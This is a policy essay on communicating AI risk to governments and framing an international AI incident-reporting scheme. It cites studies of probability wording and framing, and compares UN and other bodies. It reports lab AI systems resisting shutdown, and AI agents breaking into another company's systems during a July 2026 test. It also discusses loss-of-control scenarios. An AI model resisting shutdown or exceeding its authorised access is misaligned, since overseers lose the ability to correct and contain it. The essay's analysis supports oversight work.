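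The strength of each case depends on the measure. A ban on a whole class of AI systems does a lot of harm if the fear behind it is mistaken. A reporting scheme does less, governments can amend its forms each year, and it produces some of the missing evidence. The Panel's members list incident reporting among the ways to monitor AI systems after release, and call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". They note that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep databases of AI incidents, and that companies selling high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents.

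### Observation, extrapolation and judgement

A single paragraph about AI risk can contain observations, extrapolations and judgements, which deserve different amounts of trust. The summary of the Panel's preliminary report has an example of each. Researchers have observed AI systems in laboratories disobeying safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The prediction that AI agents will soon complete software tasks that take a human programmer days or weeks is an extrapolation, which assumes that a recent trend continues. The warning about "catastrophic outcomes" is a judgement. A minister who reads all this in two minutes could easily conclude that scientists have observed a catastrophe developing, or that all of it is speculation.

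Observations can mislead readers who forget the setting. When a system resists shutdown in a laboratory, the result shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in a bank or a hospital. The writer should therefore say where the observation comes from and how many cases there are.

Extrapolations depend on a trend continuing, and small differences in its rate soon lead to large differences in the forecast. The Panel's members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the length doubles every seven months, a system that can complete a one-day task now will be able to complete a task of about 11 days in two years. If it doubles every four months, the figure will be 64 days. An extrapolation should give both figures. It should also say what the trend measures, because completing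 longer tasks is a sign of greater ability but does not by itself show that people are losing control of AI.

Experts judge long-term risks differently, so an adviser should give a range, name the people or schools of thought at each end, and explain why they disagree. For example, Yann LeCun describes the recent incidents as engineering failures, which lets an official ask whether engineers are managing to fix such failures.

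Advisers should also say what evidence would change each forecast. A government can then adopt a position now and revise it later without embarrassment, and advisers cannot treat every outcome as confirmation of the forecast.

### What readers make of "likely"

The IPCC, which has the longest experience of expressing uncertainty to governments, uses a fixed scale in which each phrase stands for a range of probabilities. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understood four of these phrases as the IPCC meant them. The table compares the scale with readers' median answers.

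| Phrase | What the IPCC means | Median reading, phrase alone | Median reading, numbers beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | More than 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very likely | More than 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% | 33% | 17% |
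| Exceptionally unlikely | Less than 1% | Not tested | Not tested |

The participants were 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois and its surroundings, and 60% were students. They read 13 sentences, most of them unaltered from the IPCC's 2007 report, and estimated the probability that the IPCC meant to convey in each. One group received no guidance. Another could click a button at any time to see the IPCC's table of definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each probability phrase. One saw the IPCC's own range, and the other saw a narrower range inside it.

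Participants' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range 53% of the time when the text gave no numbers and 41% of the time when it did. The separate table of definitions helped only slightly, so most readers probably won't apply a definition of "likely" that an adviser puts in an annex. In a sentence about past temperatures, a quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, though the IPCC can hardly have meant anything so low.

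Readers underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones, and half of those who saw "very unlikely" without numbers took it to mean about one in three or higher. This matters for long-term AI risk because many of the probabilities discussed are small. A researcher who calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" to sound moderate may lead an official to think it is a serious possibility this decade. Adding "less than 10%" would make the sentence more accurate and less alarming.

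*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) later repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. It drew almost 11,000 responses, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016). Participants read eight sentences, either as the IPCC printed them, with its table available, or with a numerical range beside each probability phrase. They understood the phrases as the IPCC meant them 27% of the time with words alone and 40% with numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The numbers also made interpretations more similar across languages, which is useful at the UN, where delegates may negotiate from translations.

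The improvement is modest, because participants still misread the phrases most of the time, even when the correct range appeared next to them. Budescu thinks the scale is partly at fault, because the IPCC uses "very likely" and "very unlikely" for more extreme probabilities than most people do. When he and his colleagues fitted the ranges to ordinary usage, the match among Australian and British participants rose from 26% to about 40%. The results may also not apply to diplomacy, since the studies tested how members of the public understood sentences about the climate, and a delegate who has negotiated from IPCC texts for years may do better.

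A probability does not help if the event is vaguely defined. Budescu and colleagues give the example of a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, where readers may disagree about what counts as large and abrupt. "Loss of control" is even vaguer, because it could mean that an agent ignored an instruction for ten minutes or that nobody will ever be able to switch a system off.

Readers can also mistake a number for a measurement that nobody has made. The philosopher Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that IPCC authors use different statistical methods to calculate likelihoods, so their likelihood terms express only how well the evidence fits a claim under some method. For AI, there is often no statistical calculation. If 12 specialists gave their opinions and the middle half of their estimates fell between 5% and 20%, the adviser should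 report the result in those words.

### How officials respond to research findings

An official can understand a probability correctly and still react to it too much or too little. Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied this in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* with 400 people, most of whom they met at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers.

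The participants first said how much they expected a programme of cash payments or school meals to raise school enrolment, by spreading probability over a range of possible effects. Then they saw hypothetical results from two studies. The experimenters chose at random whether the news was better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether it came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. (A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is.) Afterwards the participants gave their expectations again. Vivalt and Coville could then work out *k*, the weight that each person had put on the new information:

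new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Someone who expects a gain of 2 percentage points, sees a result of 4 and revises their estimate to 3 has a *k* of 0.5. In theory, *k* should be large when the study is precise and the person was unsure beforehand, and it should not depend on whether the result is welcome.

In practice the participants gave more weight to good news. In the broader of the two main samples, *k* was about 0.17 higher for results above expectations than for results below them. In the stricter sample, which excluded people whose answers implied a *k* below 0 or above 1, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to how precise a result was, although only one of the three main tests of this was statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville calculate that someone with both biases who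 read six studies would overestimate the programme's effect by about 9%, with a margin of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers despite knowing less about the programmes, but the experiment found no significant difference in bias between the groups, so it gives researchers no grounds for thinking that only their audience is biased.

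It is unclear what counts as good news about AI. A government that hopes AI will bring growth may welcome a study that finds little danger and discount one that finds a lot. But people who are already worried can give more weight to bad news. The Living Library's *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* summarises research in which people strongly convinced of man-made warming changed their minds more after unexpectedly bad news than after unexpectedly good news. The same evidence on AI could therefore increase disagreement between governments. An adviser can reduce this risk by including findings that each side would rather not hear.

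In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided a small sum of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one person's choice. Wide confidence intervals reduced the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points and increased the share for research by 5.7. Officials who read about the uncertainty of AI risk may react the same way and pay for another study.

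How researchers present uncertainty also affects how much people value precision. In a follow-up experiment, Vivalt and Coville asked 877 online workers how many tokens they would pay for study results of varying precision. A rational person with the same prior beliefs would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise. The workers offered 22 and 17 when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw sample sizes instead, which is closer to the rational amounts but still far from them. They also paid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that conveyed the same information, which suggests that many did not know what the percentages meant.

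For AI, the equivalent of a sample size is a count of the evidence. An official learns more from "This finding rests on one incident and two laboratory studies" than from "medium confidence". This advice is an inference, because the experiments did not cover AI or diplomats, but an adviser loses nothing by following it.

### A range of futures and a list of priorities

Bengio and colleagues had to describe AI progress up to 2030, though nobody knows how fast it will be. They consider three paths plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for example because developers run short of data or energy. It could continue at its present rate, or it could "accelerate dramatically", for example if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

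The wording is short enough for others to repeat accurately. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* repeats the range almost unchanged. The wording also gives causes for the two less familiar paths, so an official knows what to watch for. News of data centres waiting years for electricity would point towards a slowdown, and evidence that AI was designing better AI with little human help would point towards acceleration.

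This range rules out almost nothing, which limits its use. "Plausible" is not on the IPCC's scale, and a reader could take the three paths to be equally probable or choose the one that suits them. An adviser can make such a range more useful by asking whether a proposal would be worthwhile on every path. Incident reporting probably would be, because the AI agents already in use could still cause accidents if progress stopped tomorrow, and governments would need early warnings even more if progress accelerated.

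The OECD brought together an Expert Group on AI Futures, whose work led to *Assessing Potential Future Artificial Intelligence Risks, Benefits and Policy Imperatives* (2024). The report selected ten priority benefits, ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The risks included more sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power and incidents in critical systems. The policy priorities included clearer liability rules, "red lines" that AI should not cross, and investment in safety research.

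A list like this suits ministries because an official with money for two projects can start from it without first deciding which forecast to believe. But it does not show how large the gaps between items are, and a rare disaster can easily rank below a common nuisance. The OECD has since researched how AI might develop. Bengio and colleagues used that research, along with work by the Forecasting Research Institute, to make the scenarios and forecasts in their 2026 report more specific. An adviser on incident reporting can use both the list and the scenarios. The OECD's list shows that experts already ranked AI incidents in critical systems among the most important risks, and the scenarios show how the need for reporting might change.

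### Rewriting "AI may escape human control"

"AI may escape human control" is a poor sentence to put before a government. "May" could mean any probability above zero, "escape" suggests science fiction, and the sentence gives no date. Readers also can't tell whether it describes something that has already happened.

An adviser writing after July 2026 can break it into three statements. The percentages here are illustrative and do not come from any survey.

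| Grade | Statement | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. The attack was eventually stopped. | New evidence that the published accounts are wrong |
| Extrapolated | If agents keep improving at their recent pace and safeguards do not, it is about as likely as not (33% to 66%) that agents will break into the systems of an essential service, such as a hospital, by the end of 2028. | Two years of independent tests in which agents stay within their limits |
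| Judged | There is a 1% to 10% chance that, by the end of 2036, an AI system will cause at least $10 billion of damage after its developer has tried and failed to shut it down. | A system that keeps running outside a test despite attempts to stop it, or a shutdown method that independent testers cannot defeat |

The statement of what was observed gives only the outcome. A government can understand why the attack matters without knowing how the agents got in, and describing the method could help someone repeat the attack. Because the statement does not claim that the agents wanted to escape or that the attack was a step towards catastrophe, it gives a sceptic little to dispute. The adviser should add that the evidence comes from the two companies and METR.

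The extrapolated statement begins with its conditions, so an official who thinks that safeguards will improve can reject the forecast without rejecting the facts, and the adviser learns where they disagree. The condition about safeguards is the less well supported of the two, because researchers have measured a trend in the length of tasks that agents can complete but have no comparable measurement for safeguards.

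The statement based on judgement most needs a note on disagreement. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely. They said that current systems may show early signs of the behaviour that loss of control would require, such as resisting shutdown, but were not yet highly capable of it, according to a summary in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That assessment came five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so anyone who cites it now should give its date and say whether it has been revised.

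Signs that a risk is rising or falling need as much care as probabilities. A drop in reported incidents could mean that fewer are happening or that companies have stopped reporting them. The drop would be informative only if reporting were compulsory or if someone outside the companies could check the count. For the same reason, "no serious incident has been reported" is weak evidence of safety in a country where nobody has a duty to report one.

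### What preparation is worth

Officials will ask what a proposal costs and whether the risk justifies it. A simple break-even calculation gives them a starting point. Let *h* be the probability of a serious AI incident in any one year, *L* the loss that preparation would avoid if it happened, and *c* the yearly cost of preparing. On average, preparing pays if

*h* × *L* > *c*

If the yearly probability is 1% and the avoidable loss is $10 billion, a scheme would be worth up to 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, a year. These figures are also illustrative, but the probability roughly matches the top of the range in the judged statement, because a 1% chance every year adds up to nearly 10% over ten years. At the bottom of that range, a 1% chance over the decade is about 0.1% a year, which would justify only up to $10 million a year.

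The calculation is most useful for finding the probability at which a measure breaks even. If a reporting scheme would cost $20 million a year, it breaks even when *h* equals *c* divided by *L*, or 0.2%. Governments then have to agree only on whether the probability is above or below 0.2%, not on its exact value. Experts who put it at 0.5% and 1% should both support the scheme, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose it on these grounds.

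It also makes the argument about waiting more concrete. At a yearly probability of 1%, putting off the $20 million scheme for a year saves $20 million and adds $100 million of expected loss. A government that wants to wait would have to believe that the delay would improve the scheme by at least $80 million. At 0.1%, waiting a year looks sensible because it saves a net $10 million on average.

All of this depends on *h*, a probability that nobody can measure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a serious accident by listing the ways valves, pumps and operators might fail and combining the probabilities. But general-purpose AI can fail in ways that nobody has listed, and experts disagree about which chains of events could cause harm as well as how likely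 they are. An adviser should therefore show the result for several values of *h*.

The avoidable loss is easy to exaggerate, because a reporting scheme prevents an attack only if somebody reads the report, understands it and changes a safeguard in time. If the scheme would prevent only a fifth of a $10 billion loss, *L* is $2 billion, and at an annual probability of 1% the scheme is worth at most $20 million a year under the formula. The formula omits what governments would learn from smaller incidents, which could be a large part of the benefit. It also omits harm that the scheme might do, for instance if criminals obtained confidential reports of weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed.

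Multiplying the size of a loss by its probability works poorly for extreme outcomes. This formula treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million, although a government could absorb the smaller loss every year and might not recover from the larger one. It also has no natural place for deaths or an irreversible loss of control. Officials have good reason to distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss, because they can justify almost any expense to prevent any imaginable catastrophe. For these extreme outcomes, the adviser should describe the harm separately and let governments decide how much caution it warrants.

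The formula also doesn't show who pays. AI companies in a few rich countries might bear most of the cost of reporting, while the bank or hospital that an agent damages could be anywhere. A government that has to pay for a scheme can therefore see it as a bad bargain even if it is clearly worthwhile for the world.

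## Framing the risk for governments with different priorities

A better estimate of the risk will not persuade a government that expects to pay for incident reporting and get little back, but an adviser can choose which part of the risk to emphasize. This is framing. Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent to promote a particular view of the problem, its causes and its remedy.

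People with different jobs would see different risks in the attack on Hugging Face. In a country that buys all its AI abroad, a finance official might see foreign software that could damage a local bank when nobody nearby knows how to respond. A defence official would notice that AI agents broke into a computer system nobody had told them to attack. A human rights lawyer would ask who compensates people if such agents expose their private data. Someone who studies long-term AI risk would see an early case of people losing control of a system. All four descriptions are accurate, but each makes a different policy response seem obvious.

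### Why some governments distrusted "safety"

Renata Dwan told Goldberg that an early division in the UN's debates on AI was between human rights and development. Civil society groups and many Western governments saw AI mainly as a human rights issue. Many developing countries had lost ground in the recession after 2008 and again during the Covid-19 pandemic, and they wanted to discuss AI as a way to catch up. Their priorities were capacity, access and inclusion.

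Some of these countries suspected during the Compact talks that "safety" was a pretext. Dwan recalls their fear that the result would resemble the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. In return, the treaty promises those members access to civilian nuclear technology, but many of them have complained for decades that export controls restrict it. A rule on who may build the most advanced AI could likewise favour the countries that already have it, so an adviser should not dismiss the suspicion as a misunderstanding.

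According to the United Nations Foundation's *AI Governance* (2026), some governments wanted a light-touch approach that would preserve innovation, others wanted stronger safeguards based on human rights, and many put capacity-building first.

Dwan thinks that agreement on risk management has grown since then, and events in September 2026 partly support her. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway launched a call, backed by 22 leaders, for control of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

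The old suspicion remains. Pakistan's foreign minister said his country took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice-president told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The agreement that Dwan describes therefore seems to cover managing AI's risks but not slowing AI down. If governments think an incident-reporting scheme is a first step towards restricting access, they will probably resist it, as some resisted "safety" in 2024.

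### What the consultations for the Global Dialogue found

According to a UN press release carried by IT-Online, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the more than 1,500 written submissions to the first Global Dialogue, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments are the ones who vote, even though they can have sent only a small share of those submissions.

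The Dialogue's co-chairs have confirmed only part of this. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Rein Tammsaar of Estonia gave the same total for the submissions, but the rankings rest on the press release. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces four areas of "emerging convergence" from the co-chairs' summary of the meeting, with no ranking by group: the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and international cooperation. None mentions loss of control.

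Readers may also take "ranked" to mean that respondents put the themes in order. The consultation form, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its own submission, listed seven themes and asked respondents to select up to four. A ministry could tick both capacity-building and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" without saying which mattered more. "First" therefore probably means the theme that most respondents in a group ticked. "Safe" could also refer to anything from a chatbot that harms a child to an agent that nobody can switch off, so the result is not evidence that most groups put long-term AI risk first.

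The result also does not mean that rich countries want safety and poor ones want technology. According to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), more than half of the written submissions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other type of organisation. An adviser who hears a ministry ask for capacity may find that researchers and charities in the same country are asking for safety.

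### Four frames compared

The table shows tendencies, and most governments use more than one frame.

| Frame | Who tends to respond | Who tends to object | What it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and access | Most developing countries | Critics of dependence on foreign AI companies | Funds, training and shared computing power |
| National security | States that develop frontier AI, and their defence and cybersecurity agencies | Countries left out of the talks | Hotlines, confidential exchanges and rules for military AI |
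| Human rights | The EU, Australia, Uruguay and many civil society groups | Governments that want development to come first | Impact assessments, duties on companies and bans |
| Human survival | AI safety researchers, some heads of AI companies, and supporters of the Finnish and Norwegian call | The United States, opponents of early regulation, and people who think present harms get too little attention | Tests before release, independent evaluation and proposals for an international institution |

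**Development and access** is the easiest frame to use at the UN. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo told the General Assembly that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" and backed the proposed fund for AI capacity. Bangladesh's prime minister asked for technology transfer and affordable access. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars who read the statements from the Global Dialogue, concluded that universal access was the one recurring theme that could deliver commitments.

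This frame can also lead to legal duties. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks governments to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law under which all countries share a duty but richer ones carry more of it. Applied to incident reporting, this principle would mean the states where AI companies are based collect the reports and pay most of the cost.

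Aneja and Gupta object to what they call the "techno-developmentalist" assumption that more access to AI is always desirable. They think it distracts from who profits when an unreliable technology spreads. Yet they include incident-reporting mechanisms among the tools that would help governments and civil society hold companies to account. An adviser whose framing they reject can therefore still have their support for incident reporting.

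**National security** gets the attention of the states whose companies know the most about AI incidents. After their September summit, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. A US executive order of June 2026 paired AI innovation with security while rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", as the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) notes. Governments have discussed military AI more often since 2023, in the General Assembly, the Security Council and a separate series of summits, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

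The drawback is that security officials prefer to share information with as few people as possible. A warning shared between Washington and Beijing doesn't help a hospital in Bridgetown unless one of the two governments passes it on. Tech Policy Press' *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* makes a related complaint that diplomats preoccupied with the rivalry between the United States and China treat developing countries as objects of that competition. Another risk is that a proposal that sounds military may fall outside the mandates of the Panel and the Global Dialogue, which deal only with civilian AI.

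A **human rights** framing draws on a large body of existing law. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI* summarises the civil society report on the Dialogue, which calls for human rights due diligence and for impact assessments before companies deploy AI. The civil society report also calls for bans on several uses, including mass biometric surveillance and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The last of these proposed bans shows that a rights argument can cover some catastrophic risks.

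Governments differ on the human rights frame. An analysis on EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law in their statements, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, did not contain the words "human rights", "dignity" or "freedom". Blocs usually leave out what their members can't agree on, so the omission does not mean that every member opposes human rights language. Uruguay, for example, belongs to the bloc.

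The rights frame works best when someone has suffered harm, which limits its use for incident reporting because a near miss has no victim. An adviser would have to argue that governments have a duty to protect people from foreseeable harm, and that they cannot foresee it if companies do not disclose near misses.

Framing the risk as a matter of **human survival** leads to the most demanding measures. The Finnish and Norwegian call is for tests before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and for governments to explore an international institution. An earlier version of this frame shaped the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, which gave governments a shared vocabulary for the risks of frontier AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI*.

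The frame also has the widest range of opponents. At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. Argentina's president promised the General Assembly that his country would not regulate AI pre-emptively. Others object to what the frame leaves out. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, the Council's briefing on existential risk did not cover effects on jobs and inequality, and the invited speakers included no women and no one from civil society or the global South. The Mail & Guardian adds that some political leaders suspect AI companies of warning about catastrophe to get rules that protect their own dominance.

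A country's region or income doesn't reliably predict which framing it will accept. South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Finnish and Norwegian call, while India did not. Türkiye's president asked for a UN convention on AI. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks for agreed "red lines", which many people would associate with Western safety researchers. The UN publishes leaders' General Assembly speeches by country, so before writing to a government, an adviser can check what it has said in those speeches, which takes an hour or two.

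António Guterres often combines frames. When he opened the Global Dialogue, he warned that an AI divide could become "a development gap, a security gap and a sovereignty gap", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He also argued that incompatible national rules raise costs and protect nobody. A speech to the whole membership has to offer something to everyone, but a two-page brief for one ministry will be clearer if it starts with one concern.

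### What experiments say about framing

People who work on present harms often fear that talk of human extinction draws attention away from them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

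This is good evidence that readers do not simply replace one worry with another. But it addresses only part of the complaint about the Security Council, because a three-hour meeting has room for only so many speakers and a secretariat has a fixed number of staff. The experiments also did not test what happens after years of such headlines.

*Biased Policy Professionals* (Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri, 2019) studied people closer to the work of intergovernmental bodies. The participants were staff of the World Bank and the UK's Department for International Development, which then ran British aid. They became more willing to gamble when the researchers described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains.

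The experiment on confirmation bias is more relevant to AI. Staff interpreted a table of numbers. Some were told that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and others that they showed whether minimum wage laws reduce poverty. The numbers were identical, but staff who were told they concerned the minimum wage interpreted them less accurately, and their mistakes tended to favour their own political views. In a further experiment, discussion with colleagues appeared to reduce some of the biases.

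A delegate who already believes that "safety" is a pretext might misread a table of AI incidents, and better figures alone would not help much. It might help if the country's own bank regulator or cybersecurity team examined the figures before anyone attached a proposal to them, and then discussed them with the foreign ministry.

These findings don't transfer directly to diplomats. Members of the public answered Hoes and Gilardi's questions alone, within minutes and with nothing at stake. Aid officials are a closer match because they read evidence as part of their job, but they also answered as individuals. A diplomat in a negotiation follows instructions that several ministries may have agreed on, and hears opposing governments frame the same issue differently. The instructions and the competing framings probably both weaken the effect of any one adviser's wording. Framing may matter more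 earlier, when an official in the capital decides whether AI incidents belong to the ministry of trade, defence or justice, because that choice determines who writes the diplomat's instructions. Neither study tested this, so it is a guess based on how governments work.

### Whether reframing dilutes the measure

Safety researchers can reasonably object that if they present loss of control as a development issue, governments may agree to a development programme and do nothing about loss of control.

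The New Delhi summit of February 2026 supports the objection. Its organisers chose a broad theme of shared benefits and ended up with a voluntary declaration. The United States, which had refused to sign the previous summit's statement, signed this one, even though the head of its delegation said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that American support showed how little the declaration required, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The computer scientist Stuart Russell was less dismissive, calling the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urging countries to build binding ones on them. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) similarly criticises the UN as a whole for concentrating on the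 use of AI and neglecting oversight of the companies that supply it.

But a text can be weak for reasons other than its framing. The Bletchley Park declaration put safety first and was not binding either. The Finnish and Norwegian call asks for much more, and neither the United States nor China has signed it. So far, governments with large AI industries seem to have avoided binding rules however the risk is framed, so a researcher who insists on the language of survival may lose supporters without getting a stronger measure.

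Capacity-building can also be part of safety. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, argue from south-east Asia that countries cannot govern AI safely without trained regulators, auditors and incident responders. If nobody in a country can recognise an AI incident, its government will report none, and other governments will not learn from what happened there.

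The reply holds only if the measure itself stays the same when it is reframed. An adviser should list the scheme's essential parts before deciding how to present it. For incident reporting, these might be a duty to report near misses as well as actual harm, a deadline, and a named office in each country that receives the lessons. If a ministry likes the development version but proposes regional workshops and drops the duty to report, the result is a different proposal, and the adviser should say so.

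### Where emphasis becomes misleading

Every brief leaves things out, and leading with what matters to the reader is ordinary courtesy. The selection becomes misleading when it gives the reader a false belief that could affect their decision.

An adviser can mislead a government without writing a false sentence. Suppose an adviser tells a defence ministry that the July incident was "a cyberattack on an American technology company". This is correct, but the reader will probably suspect a foreign state, when the AI agents responsible came from another American company's test. The adviser could stress the security implications just as strongly and add who ran the test. Similarly, an adviser who tells one government that the chance of a severe incident is 1% to 10% should not call it "remote" to another in order to sound calmer.

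It is harder to decide which motives an adviser should disclose. An adviser who cares most about human survival need not open with it when approaching a government that cares most about its banks, just as a doctor who recommends exercise for a patient's heart need not begin with its effect on mood. But motives matter when they suggest where a proposal may lead. If the adviser hopes that incident reports will one day justify limits on the most advanced AI, a government worried about "gatekeeping" would want to know before it sponsors the reporting scheme. Concealing that hope would be a form of the stealth advocacy that Pielke criticised.

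A practical safeguard is to write one full proposal that gives every reason for the scheme, including the long-term ones, and attach it to every brief, changing only the covering page. The adviser should then ask whether they would mind if the governments exchanged covering pages. Diplomats compare documents, especially within blocs that negotiate together. A developing country that finds a different promise in a brief for Washington will have good reason to think its suspicion of "safety" was correct.

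### The incident-reporting proposal for two governments

For a state that develops frontier AI, the covering page could begin with national security. This version is written with the United States in mind:

> In July 2026, AI agents from one American company broke into the systems of another. Similar failures may be happening abroad without American officials hearing of them. Under this proposal, companies would report serious incidents and near misses to their own government, and governments would exchange the lessons in a common format. No international body would approve or block AI models.

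The last sentence answers Kratsios's objection, but it is honest only if the full proposal contains no such power. The page could add that the principle of communicating about incidents is already accepted in the channel with China. American officials would still worry about leaks, so the page should explain when details would be shared and what would stay confidential. A Chinese version would need separate research, because China regulates AI tightly at home and its companies face different rules.

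A small importing state has less control over what it buys and fewer people to deal with a failure. The Mail & Guardian argues that such countries may bear a disproportionate share of the risks, from fraud and cyberattacks to automated decisions based on foreign data. A covering page for Barbados could begin:

An AI agent built abroad could disrupt a bank or hospital in Barbados before anyone there knew it had failed elsewhere. Under this proposal, a named office in Barbados would receive lessons from serious incidents and near misses in other countries, along with help acting on them. Barbados would also have a say in what counts as serious.

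This page offers access to information and a part in making the rules. Mia Mottley told the General Assembly that every state should have the opportunity to shape rules on AI, and according to the Berliner Zeitung she also wants purchases to be conditional on the right to switch off the product. The same purchase contracts could include a duty to inform customers of incidents. The page should acknowledge that this duty would not cover everything, because many applications in Africa, Asia and Latin America run on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and operate without a contract with the developer. It should also mention training for local responders, since Amandeep Singh Gill told Goldberg that countries need both information about incidents and the national capacity to evaluate AI.

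Both pages would include the same sentence about the long term, such as "Near misses may also give early warning that people are losing the ability to control advanced AI, although experts disagree about how likely that is." Neither government has to share this concern to support the scheme, but both would know that the concern is one of the reasons for the scheme.

The two governments differ on parts of the scheme itself, however it is worded. The United States would want reports to stay confidential, while Barbados would want enough detail to protect a bank. Mottley also wants AI companies to pay for the damage their agents do, but companies will report less if their reports can be used against them in court. In the full proposal, the adviser has to settle who sees which details and whether a report can support a claim for compensation, and then give both governments the same answer.

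## Choosing which body to address

The United States and Barbados both belong to the UN, but Barbados is not a member of the OECD, the G7 (seven large industrial democracies) or the G20 (19 large economies, the EU and the African Union). An adviser who takes the incident-reporting proposal to one of those smaller groups excludes Barbados from the drafting. The UN General Assembly includes every UN member, so an adviser who goes there must also deal with governments that want no scheme at all.

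### Five questions about a body

It helps to start by writing the measure as one sentence that shows who has to do what, such as "companies report to their governments, and governments exchange the lessons". The adviser can then ask:

1. Which bodies have a mandate that covers this?
2. Which states must take part for it to work?
3. What decision rule applies, and who could use it to block the measure?
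4. How soon could the body decide?
5. How binding would the result be, and how binding does it need to be?

Advising a body is rarely worth the effort if it has no mandate or does not include the states that matter, however fast it works. Speed and legal force help in choosing among the remaining bodies.

In an incident reporting scheme, the governments of countries where companies develop frontier AI have to collect the reports, and governments everywhere need to receive the lessons. An intergovernmental body's legal force matters less than it may seem, because such bodies almost never bind companies directly. Whichever body backs the scheme, a company's duty to report has to come from national or EU law. A treaty would help mainly if governments were likely to break a non-binding promise to share what they learn.

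### Eight bodies compared

The table applies the five questions to incident reporting. The speeds are rough and come from past decisions on AI where there are any.

| Body | Relevant mandate | United States and China | Decision rule | Speed | Most it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Civilian AI, through the Panel and the Global Dialogue | Both | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions; usually consensus | 11 months from the Compact to the resolution on the Panel | Recommendations to states; binding tasks for UN staff |
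| UN Security Council | Threats to peace | Both, each with a veto | Nine of 15 votes, and no veto from the five permanent members | Days, if the permanent members agree | Decisions that bind every UN member |
| OECD | AI principles and a database of AI incidents | United States only | Consensus, though a member can abstain without blocking | About a year | Recommendations; decisions that bind members are possible but rare |
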